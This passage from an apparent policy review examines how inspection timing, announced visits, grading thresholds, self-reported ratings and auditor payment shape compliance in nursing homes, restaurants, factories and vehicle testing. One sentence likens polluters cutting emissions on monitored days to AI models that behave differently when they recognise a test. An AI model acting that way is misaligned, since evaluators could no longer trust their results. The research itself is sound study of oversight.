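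The regulator loses 1.5 points of information because random timing leaves some homes without a visit for a long time. Nearly 47 of the 56.3 points come from lasting differences between homes, which a regulator would learn over the years on any of these schedules. Random timing loses about a sixth of the remaining 10 points or so, which depend on how recent the last inspection is. It would also break current law, because with a constant chance of 1 in 53 each week, roughly three in ten gaps between inspections would exceed the 15-month limit. A regulator could keep the deadline and still send inspectors back early to a few homes chosen at random. Existing practice provides some evidence for this, since homes reduced their effort more slowly after an inspection in states where the gaps between inspections varied more.

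The totals are less certain than the 95 percent interval suggests. For the current schedule, it runs from 841 to 930 lives, but it seems to cover only uncertainty about the model's own parameters. It leaves out uncertainty about how strongly effort affects survival, which could move the total by about 30 percent either way. The model also omits any benefit from faults that homes correct after a visit, because it counts only the effort they make in anticipation of one. The estimates have changed between drafts, although the ranking of the schedules has not. The first version by Gandhi and colleagues, from November 2025, put the current benefit at 851 lives and the gain from random timing at 12 percent. A summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Shi teaches, uses those older figures.

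### What changes when inspectors arrive

The jump in effort during an inspection is shorter but much larger than the slow changes between inspections. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, tracked staffing day by day in nearly every American nursing home. On the peak day, an average home added 10.2 hours of work by nurses (26 percent of the usual difference between a weekday and a weekend) and 6.6 hours by nurse assistants (38 percent). It also used more therapists, social workers, dietitians and administrators, and more of the nursing came from better-qualified staff.

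Homes also reduced the number of residents. Admissions fell by 9 percent on the peak day, and discharges of people who came back within two weeks rose by 4 percent. Nearly all the additional returns were to the same home, mostly after a hospital stay. Both changes make a home look better staffed without obviously helping the people who need care.

Almost all of this ended the day after the inspection. Staff hours fell to their usual level or slightly below it, and admissions recovered. The vaccination rate stayed higher for a little longer because vaccinated people remained vaccinated, but new arrivals diluted the gain within two weeks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that homes call in some of the extra staff to show inspectors round and answer their questions, so the added hours probably overstate the improvement in care.

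The two studies differ on whether homes prepare in the last few days before an inspection. Chen and Dillender could not rule this out, because they had reliable dates only for the end of each inspection. Temporary discharges and vaccinations also peaked earlier than staffing did, which could mean that some homes had begun to prepare. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request, and those dates placed the apparent early rise in staffing within the inspection. But an official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible, told Chen and Dillender that the recorded start dates are not always right.

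### Why the ratings still rank homes

If homes temporarily improve to impress inspectors, their ratings should overstate how good they usually are. The ratings can still rank homes roughly correctly, as long as bad homes cannot improve enough for a week to overtake good ones.

Chen and Dillender tested this by looking at deaths. Highly and poorly rated homes may attract people in different states of health, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore used distance. People tend to enter a home near where they live, so someone who lives closer to a highly rated home than to a poorly rated one is more likely to enter it, for a reason that has little to do with how ill they are. Across 5.6 million stays, going to a home with an above-average inspection rating lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. The difference lasted for at least a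 year and was larger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection.

Ratings explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how nursing homes affect their residents' survival, so they are a weak guide for a family choosing between two homes. They are even weaker evidence that a home meets a minimum standard, because a home can pass a staffing test by having enough staff for five days a year. CMS uses inspection results both to rank homes for the public and to decide which may receive government funds.

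Some improvements do last. Chen and Dillender studied 14 types of citation where they could measure the cited problem afterwards, and compared homes that received each type with homes that did not. After some citations, care improved within one or two quarters and stayed better. The citations that had little effect tended to have vaguer criteria and smaller fines. They found little sign that a citation for one fault led a home to improve anything else, or that neighbouring homes responded.

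CMS has recently decided to inspect some homes less thoroughly. According to the Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the change, about 12 percent of homes that CMS considers lower-risk were to receive a shorter inspection from September 2026, with fewer checks and a smaller sample of residents. Ratings carry some information about deaths, so it is reasonable to use them to direct inspectors' time. But a less thorough inspection is also less likely to detect problems, which gives homes less reason to keep standards up as the visit approaches.

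### Do surprise visits find more faults?

Nursing homes know roughly when inspectors will come but not the exact day. Many other organisations know the day months ahead, and some use the time to make themselves look better than usual. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists tactics that earlier research found in hospitals, such as putting the most compliant staff on shift and steering assessors away from problem areas. Since July 2023, Australia has required hospitals to accept accreditation visits at short notice, which can mean 48 hours. Scanlan and colleagues found little evidence on whether short-notice visits improve care.

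The best test of whether unannounced inspections get different results from announced ones comes from Denmark, and it found no significant difference. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. All the hospitals expected assessors on a particular date, but the assessors visited the unannounced group about three months early. They checked 113 indicators across many departments and judged that hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 percent of checks at unannounced visits and 96.5 percent at announced ones. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points lower at unannounced visits to 1.3 points higher, which rules out the 5-point gap the researchers had expected.

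However, managers at the Danish hospitals had little reason to prepare, even if they knew the inspection date, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Normal Danish accreditation visits also carried no formal penalty, although their results were public. The trial shows that notice makes little difference when nothing depends on the outcome, as the deterrence condition also predicts when the penalty is zero.

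Advance notice seems to matter more in Finnish food plants, where bad grades lead to follow-up inspections. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) examined 5,550 inspections of meat, fish and dairy plants. Inspectors found serious faults at 16.4 percent of unannounced routine visits and 6.7 percent of announced ones. The gap was widest for faults that staff can fix in an hour. Serious faults with protective clothing were nearly eight times as common at unannounced visits, while those with sampling and laboratory tests were about twice as common. The plants were not randomly assigned, and inspectors may have chosen unannounced visits for plants they distrusted. But distrust alone would not explain why the gap was so much wider for the faults that are quickest to fix.

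Finnish plants also did worse after longer gaps between inspections. The gap was about 6 percent longer before inspections that ended in one of the two lowest grades than before those that ended in the top grade. But American nursing homes had slightly fewer faults after longer gaps. One possible reason for the difference is that the faults linked to long gaps in Finland were mostly in maintenance, cleanliness and routine testing, which deteriorate slowly, while a nursing home can add staff as an inspection becomes more likely. Finnish plants also had less need to stay ready, because inspectors announced most routine visits in advance.

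The hurricane study by Festa and colleagues fits this theory less easily. Under the theory, managers should be most careful when an inspection is overdue, because inspectors could come any week. But residents of homes with overdue inspections went to hospital more often after the storm. Managers may have concluded that an agency so far behind schedule was unlikely to come soon, however long they had waited.

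American hospitals seem to provide better care while inspectors are visiting. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, inspects them without notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks, or about one fewer death for every 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93 percent in inspection weeks and 6.41 percent in the others, although the confidence interval for the adjusted difference only just excludes zero.

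Unlike the nursing homes, the hospitals did not admit fewer patients during inspections, so they probably did not improve their figures by turning people away. We do not know what staff did differently. Healthcare Dive reports that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if staff were as vigilant all year as they are during the week of an inspection, but that assumes staff could sustain the effort.

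### When does notice help?

Notice can also give people time to learn. In 2010 the health department in Utah's Salt Lake Valley randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and kept others on the usual surprise visits. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89 percent and those of dirty equipment by 81 percent, while the other group showed no significant change. But staff can correct both problems shortly before a visit, and Kosola and colleagues cite the result as an example of notice affecting the items that are easiest to fix. The result is weak evidence that the kitchens were cleaner on ordinary days.

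A better test is to announce one visit and then return without warning. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, by Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, describes how Minneapolis did this from 2002. The announced visit began with a long interview in which the inspector and the person in charge discussed that kitchen's hazards. An ordinary inspection followed, and within a year the inspector came back unannounced.

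At surprise visits before the interview, inspectors cited 43 percent of restaurants because the person in charge did not know enough about preventing foodborne disease. At surprise visits afterwards, they cited 30 percent for this. Citations for cross-contamination, such as raw meat touching salad, fell from 20 to 9 percent. Neither rate changed significantly over the same period in restaurants that had no announced visit. Violations involving dirty floors and poorly maintained equipment fell in both groups, so the interviews may not have contributed to that decline.

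Inspectors decided which restaurants to visit first, and the ones they chose already had more of several violations, so regression to the mean could explain part of the improvement. Complaints of foodborne illness rose in these restaurants, from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months. Reske and colleagues think this is probably because the restaurants were larger and served more people, though they suggest owners may also have become more willing to report illness. The study therefore supports the idea that restaurants can learn from a planned visit, but it doesn't show that fewer diners fell ill.

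Advance notice is most useful when the inspector wants to change how people work and needs the right people present, but it is most harmful when the inspector needs to see an ordinary day. The Minneapolis programme separated these purposes by teaching at an announced visit and later making a surprise visit to check whether the teaching had lasted.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air pollution monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure the air over these monitors every day and found that it was significantly worse on unmonitored days.

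The difference came from brief reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. They have a motive to do so, because the readings determine whether their area complies.

An official who looked only at the monitor readings could not have discovered this, since every reading might be accurate and the average still too low. AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test pose a similar problem for their evaluators. For air pollution, a fairly simple remedy is to run the monitors continuously or on days that nobody outside the agency can predict.

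## When do inspections produce only box-ticking?

Zou could show that the air was dirtier on unmonitored days because satellites measured it every day. The best test for box-ticking is similarly whether the scored measure improves while an independent measure of the same hazard does not. New York's restaurant grades and the self-reported parts of American nursing-home ratings both show this pattern, although the independent measures are crude. The evidence on safety-management certificates is mixed. An American study found fewer injuries after certification, but a Danish one found no further improvement.

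### A test for box-ticking

Suppose a city with 10,000 restaurants starts to grade them and deducts points for warm fridges. Inspectors find warm fridges in 30 percent of kitchens the year before grading starts and in 12 percent the year after. Each year the city also sends technicians who have no part in the grading to 400 randomly chosen kitchens, without notice. They find warm fridges in 32 percent of those kitchens the year before and 30 percent the year after.

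The technicians' figures show a fall of 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 4. Even a fall of 8 points would be less than half of the improvement the inspectors recorded, so most of that improvement did not happen in the fridges. If the technicians had visited only 40 kitchens a year and found similar percentages, the interval would extend about 20 points either side of the estimate, and the city could not tell box-ticking from a real improvement.

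The independent measure must also be unaffected by the scheme itself. Complaints from diners are a doubtful check on a new grading scheme, because the grades posted in restaurant windows may prompt people to complain.

The Seattle trial came close to this design. County inspectors recorded a fall in serious violations, but outside contractors did not confirm it. The inspectors had probably become more reluctant to cite such violations, a form of box-ticking that can occur even when owners are honest.

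### Three explanations

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. A safety committee, for example, reassures regulators and customers whether or not it makes the work safer. Following the formal rules closely can interfere with the work, so managers keep the committee but let staff carry on as before, a separation sociologists call decoupling. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found a small group of certified workplaces that had many formal safety processes but did little specific prevention. Those processes could be window dressing.

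In the 1990s Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued that because auditors cannot watch every task, they find it easier to check the firm's own system of control, such as whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed the form. Firms then organise their work to leave records that an auditor can check, he argued, and problems that leave no such record get less attention. Hohnen and Hasle found something similar in Denmark in *Making work environment auditable*. Certified safety systems that complied with the standard still did not deal well with complex problems in the work environment, and certification changed which topics firms addressed.

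The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a more general account in 1991. When a person has several tasks and a reward depends on only some of them, effort moves towards those and away from the rest. Suppose a kitchen manager spends five hours a week on floors and labels, which the inspector scores, and five on supervising handwashing, which the inspector rarely sees. Each weekly hour on floors and labels prevents one illness a year, and each hour on handwashing prevents three, so the manager prevents 20. A grading scheme leads the manager to move three hours to floors and labels. The score rises, but the number of illnesses prevented falls to

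**8 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14**

If the manager instead adds three hours for floors and labels without cutting the time for handwashing, the number rises to 23. The danger is therefore greatest when scored and unscored tasks compete for the same time. Under the first two theories the hazard may stay the same, but under this one it can get worse. The possible trade-off between staff injuries and residents' care in Li's nursing-home study would be an example.

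### Restaurant scores just inside the A grade

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions. San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947, and a score of 90 out of 100 earns an A. In the latest inspections, 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 and two scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C.

Inspectors probably help restaurants reach the 90 points needed for an A. Hundreds of restaurants score 90 and almost none score 89. Owners may have learned over six decades to clean just enough for an A, but few could control their score that exactly. One San Diego inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that when a restaurant was at 89, "I usually warn somebody at that point." Owners can also pay for a new inspection. Of 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90, half were back above it within about a week,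 and nearly a quarter within a day.

The scores behind San Diego's letter grades still help predict how a restaurant will score next time. A restaurant that scored below 95 had a 47 percent chance of scoring 95 or more at its next inspection, compared with 80 percent for one that scored 95 or more. Diners who see only the letter learn almost none of this. Ho had no independent measure of hygiene in San Diego, so the figures show grade inflation but not whether the kitchens became safer.

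New York is a better test because it introduced grades in July 2010 and Ho had data from before and after. The city adds points for violations, and a total below 14 earns an A. A restaurant that misses an A gets a second inspection about a month later, and that score decides its grade.

| | Inspections with 13 points | Inspections with 14 points | Share of the two with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grading | 1,424 | 1,784 | 44% |
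| After grading | 3,923 | 1,416 | 73% |

After grading began, roughly 1,550 more inspections ended in 13 points than the 2,370 or so that would have if the share had stayed at 44 percent. The clustering at 13 points was sharpest at second inspections, when the grade was at stake. Average scores did not improve and may have worsened slightly.

The city's health department nevertheless presented the grades as a success. It reported that 38 percent of restaurants with 14 to 27 points at the first inspection earned an A at the second. But 39 percent of all restaurants earned an A at the first inspection, so random scoring could have produced the same result. The share of restaurants displaying an A could also rise without kitchens getting cleaner, because inspectors returned sooner to restaurants with poor scores and gave them another chance at an A, while restaurants that already had an A kept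 it for about a year.

Ho used complaints and internet searches as independent measures. Calls about restaurants to the city's information line, including reports of food poisoning, did not fall after grading began. Searches for "food poisoning" rose by 6 points on a 100-point index relative to nearby areas without grades (confidence interval −2 to 14). The grades may have made people more likely to complain, as Ho acknowledges, and searches are a rough guide to illness. The data also cover only the first year and a half of grading. Salmonella infections later fell in the city, but they fell almost as fast in the suburbs. The evidence suggests box-ticking around the threshold but does not rule out a modest health benefit.

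New York's scores were also much less consistent than San Diego's. A restaurant's previous score explained about a quarter of the variation in scores in San Diego and less than 2 percent in New York. One falafel shop in Greenwich Village received 59 points, then 5, 16, 9, 27 and 26. Ho suggests that the scoring sheet may be too detailed for inspectors to apply consistently. For example, thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area counted for 6 points, and thirty-one counted for 7. A sharp threshold is especially hard to defend when scores are this noisy, because the difference between an A and a B may be due to chance.

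The threshold also changed where inspectors spent their time. Before grading, 8 to 15 percent of inspections were return visits to check the restaurants with the worst scores. After grading began, that share fell below 5 percent, as inspectors spent more time on second inspections to settle grades. Of these second inspections, 58 percent were at restaurants that had scored in the B range. Holmström and Milgrom's theory therefore applies to inspectors as well as restaurants. The effect of this shift on illness is unknown, partly because scores predict outbreaks poorly.

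### Stars based on nursing homes' own figures

CMS, which rates nursing homes from one to five stars, relied on both inspectors' visits and figures that the homes supplied. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, examined 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013. The inspection set the initial number of stars, and the homes' own reports on staffing and quality of care could then add or remove up to two. Those reports could therefore raise a home with an average inspection to five stars.

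Between 2009 and 2013, the share of homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40 to 60 percent, while inspection ratings barely changed. That contrast proves little by itself, because inspection stars are relative. According to the trade outlet Chief Healthcare Executive, only the top 10 percent of homes in each state can receive five, so inspection ratings would stay flat even if every home improved.

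Han and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of inflation:

1. They compared the possible gain from extra stars with the stars that homes actually gained. Average profit was $10.44 per resident per day at three-star homes and $16.88 at five-star homes. Homes with more to gain were more likely to add stars through self-reporting.
2. They compared self-reported ratings with inspections. The correlation was only about 0.2 in the same year and slightly negative, at −0.09, with the following year's inspection.
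3. They compared ratings with patients' complaints to the state. Homes with the same inspection rating generally had similar numbers of complaints, whether or not their own figures had raised their overall rating. Homes with the same overall rating but different inspection ratings had different numbers.
4. They built a model of the ratings that honest homes would receive, and counted the homes whose actual ratings exceeded its upper limit.

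The first step is weak evidence because the method partly guarantees the association. A home with five inspection stars has no possible gain and cannot add a star. The correlations are more suggestive, but inspectors and self-reports may measure different aspects of care.

Complaints come closest to the test for box-ticking because homes do not compile them. Homes with more self-reported stars generally did not have fewer complaints, although one comparison among homes with four inspection stars did show a difference. The researchers counted complaints regardless of severity, and larger homes may receive more because they have more residents.

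For the fourth step, Han and colleagues treated 1,345 yearly records as honest because the home had not gained stars and had relatively few complaints. The model flagged 184 of the other 3,033 records as likely inflation, which is 6 percent of that group and about 4 percent of all the records. With a looser statistical limit, it flagged 379. But a home that gained stars through excellent care was excluded from the honest group, so the model might wrongly flag it. The model could also miss a home that exaggerated only a little. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), the final version of the study, estimated a range of 6 to 8.5 percent, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. These estimates come from a statistical model, not from checks of homes' records.

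CMS later added payroll data to its staffing reports. This makes it harder for nursing homes to report staff they don't have, but they can still bring in extra staff for the week of an inspection.

### Can a safety certificate mean fewer injuries?

If Power is right, box-ticking should be common in certified safety-management systems. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for these systems until ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia on workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 required firms to have certain processes and procedures, but they did not have to reach a particular injury rate to be certified.

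Certified workplaces may be safer because safer firms are more likely to seek certification (selection) or because certification makes firms safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found both in American data for 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers also matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and used difference-in-differences to compare how their injuries changed. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent.

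This is a good result on the test for box-ticking, because the injury figures came from a government survey and not from the certifier. But the estimate is about twice the 9 percent effect of an inspection in OSHA's lottery. Unlike the workplaces in the lottery, these firms chose to seek certification, and a firm that does so may hire a better safety manager or replace old machines at the same time. Matching cannot remove such differences if the data do not record them. There were also few certified workplaces, roughly 300 according to BSI, a certification body with a commercial interest in the result.

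A Danish study found the safety gap but no later improvement. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters' rate of severe accidents was already 0.86 times that of the others. Three years after certification, it was 0.85 times. The change relative to the others was therefore

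**0.85 ÷ 0.86 = 0.99**

or a fall of about 1 percent, far too small to distinguish from chance. Selection would explain this pattern, but so would improvements that firms made while preparing for the certificate. In the second case certification would have worked, but before the certifier signed anything.

Safety certificates are also hard to evaluate in Denmark because certified firms were exempt from the state's initial safety inspection, as Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen explain in *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*. The Danish comparison may therefore be partly between private audits and government inspections. If both reduce accidents, the comparison could hide the benefit of each.

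Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, studied 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents. Before adjusting for industry and size, certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment, certification was weakly associated with fewer minor accidents and had no association with serious ones. The researchers suggest that many firms in dangerous industries want the certificate for their image. But the study looked at firms only once, so it could not show whether dangerous firms had improved to an average accident rate after certification.

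Alsan and Yang's randomised jail trial avoids selection bias, and the fall in deaths suggests that procedural standards can reduce harm. No comparable trial exists for OHSAS 18001, so the 20 percent estimate is promising but unconfirmed.

### When is box-ticking most likely?

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not every case has all of them. Kenya's clinic inspections had some of these conditions too, but they led to real improvements in equipment.

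| Scheme | Known scoring rule | Sharp threshold | Source of the inputs | Hazard that is costly to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes | A or B | Inspectors with some discretion | Food handling between visits |
| Nursing-home stars | Yes | Each extra star | Inspectors and the homes themselves | Daily care |
| OHSAS 18001 | Yes | Certified or not | Largely the firm's own records | Everyday working practices |
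| Kenya's clinic checklist | Yes | Several score bands | Inspectors with a standard protocol | How staff treat patients |

Managers who know the scoring rule know which items will earn points. They also know how to comply, so keeping the rule secret would remove much of the value of inspection. A regulator can instead publish the rule but vary which items it checks in detail.

With a sharp threshold, a single point matters a great deal at the cutoff but very little elsewhere. This puts pressure on inspectors, who must defend a B to an angry owner who missed an A by one point. Publishing the score alongside the grade would reduce that pressure and give diners in San Diego more information than the letter alone.

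A firm that reports the inputs to its own score can raise the score without changing anything else. A visit by an outside auditor helps only if the auditor reports truthfully, which is less certain when the firm pays the auditor. Regulators score substitutes such as paperwork because the hazard itself is hard to observe.

Kenya's clinics did more than paperwork, probably in part because inspectors could see for themselves whether a clinic had the equipment. How safely staff treated patients was much harder to check, and it did not measurably improve.

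## Does it matter who inspects and who pays?

Private auditors can report what their clients want to hear. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories falsely reported about 29 percent of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work, false reports fell by about 80 percent and the factories polluted less. Vehicle testing in Chile suggests that letting clients choose their inspector causes more problems than having them pay. Government inspectors have no clients to please, but what they report still depends on how well they know a site and how many other sites they have visited that day.

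### How Gujarat's factories chose their auditors

Gujarat's pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court tried to make up for weak government inspections by requiring plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a private audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system. Each plant chose an audit firm and paid it directly. A team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to both the plant and the regulator.

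The court had included safeguards. Each team needed four members with relevant degrees, had to renew its certification every two years, and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing a false report and close a plant that failed to file an audit report.

These safeguards seemed to have failed, judging by the price of audits. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. Proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about $800, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Because the regulator did not act on the audits,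 industry then went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

### What the reform changed

Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants that needed this type of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose 233 for the reform. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the plants in the reform, the rules changed as follows:

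1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool of money raised for the study, not from the plant.
3. The fee was fixed at about $900, whatever the auditor reported. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
4. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but the visits were unannounced.
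5. From the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.

### Fewer false reports

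Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| Share of readings | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, back-checks | Reform, auditors | Reform, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
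| Between 75 and 100% of the limit, chimney particles | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The gap between auditors' reports and back-checks was 29 percentage points under the old rules and 5 under the reform. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 16 to 31 points. The plants back-checked under the old rules were not a random sample, because the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked under the reform, so the gap across all of Gujarat's audits may not have been exactly 29 points.

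The second row of the table shows that auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. However, 59 percent of the back-checks were over the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have clustered just below it too. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits did, so some auditors had made clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring the real one.

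Advance notice cannot explain much of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would take place, so a plant could have run its filters only for the audit. But plants under the reform had the same notice, and their gap was small.

The reform also changed how individual firms reported, so it did not work simply by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reform than when the plant had hired it.

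### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at 408 plants. The researchers left out those that were also in a separate experiment with extra government inspections. Among the rest, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than at those under the old rules. The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be small. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed.

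The result also depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's penalties, which were rarely severe for plants slightly over the limit but often severe for those far above it, so an honest report put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of a severe penalty.

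Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the cost figure is incomplete and that the estimate of the harm from pollution may not apply to Gujarat.

### Which part of the reform worked?

We can't tell from the experiment which part of the reform mattered, because every plant in the reform received all its parts. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably have failed alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no better work, or share the fee with the plant. If auditors were not assigned at random, one who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And if the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford to take all the measurements.

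When auditors in the trial began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants under the reform rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Duflo and colleagues interpret this as a separate effect of the bonus. But they also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so many plants probably had a new auditor, and new inspectors tend to report more problems. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks help. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been back-checked.

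The bonus was probably too small by itself to make auditors report honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel and sampling cost an auditor about $520 per audit, while the gap between the highest and lowest fee was $350. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have gained from making up the readings. Those who measured properly may have feared losing their certificate or their place in the programme. Some may have preferred to do the job well once plants could no longer drop them for it.

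In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules so that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. It is uncertain whether the gains will last, because the experiment ran for only two years and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people checking the auditors' work might eventually begin to collude with them.

### Garages that compete for drivers

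Most American states that test vehicle emissions use private garages, aiming for better service, lower costs and more choice. The driver chooses the garage and pays for the test. A garage that passes the car may also keep the driver's repair business, which can be worth far more than the test.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 7 percent of cars failed, that increase equals a little over 1 percent of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

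Garages in crowded areas might see cleaner cars or learn from their neighbours, but several comparisons point to competition:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not pass more cars when they had neighbours.
- The effect appeared only for cars from before the 2001 model year, when a rule change made it harder for mechanics to pass a car by wiping the fault codes from its computer.
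- New garages, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

As in Gujarat, readings in vehicle testing cluster at the legal limit. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of results drops sharply at that limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

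Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where many towns have only one testing company. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied 13 local markets in which the government let in another company. They compared the same cars, all at least ten years old, at the same stations before and after the rival arrived. The chance of passing the full inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from about 90 to 95 percent, roughly halving the failure rate. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known as lenient before drivers had a choice.

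Chilean inspection stations are not allowed to repair cars, so they had no repair business to protect. Government officials also visited each station about once a week without warning, but the visits did not prevent the increase. Officials could check that the equipment worked, but had difficulty telling whether staff had manipulated a test.

Barahona and colleagues think competition had little effect in New York because most garages there already had competitors. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, Chile, they also found almost no effect. In New York, too, the first nearby competitor seemed to matter about three times as much as the average one.

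They also report that air pollution rose by about 20 percent in markets that gained a competitor. That is surprisingly large, because cars are only one source of the fine particles they measured. The government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing, and that growth could itself have increased pollution. The rise in pass rates is better supported, although the estimate is smaller and less precise without a separate long-term trend for each station.

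### Is the problem payment or choice?

Chilean drivers pay for their tests whether their town has one testing company or several, but stations became more lenient when drivers could choose another company. Having clients pay for inspections may therefore do little harm if they cannot switch inspectors. The results from Gujarat are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because the reform there changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

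This distinction matters because it is often easier to take away a client's choice than to find public money for audits. Barahona and colleagues propose auctioning the right to test all the cars in a town to a single company. Another option is to assign each driver to a station and charge drivers for switching. A regulator could also assign auditors to factories and fund the central pool with a levy on those factories. AI developers that hire their own auditors could shop around, as Gujarat's factories could.

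A factory can still offer a bribe to an auditor it did not choose, and an audit company with no rivals has little to fear from dissatisfied clients. Back-checks are therefore useful even when auditors are randomly assigned.

### Private food audits before two outbreaks

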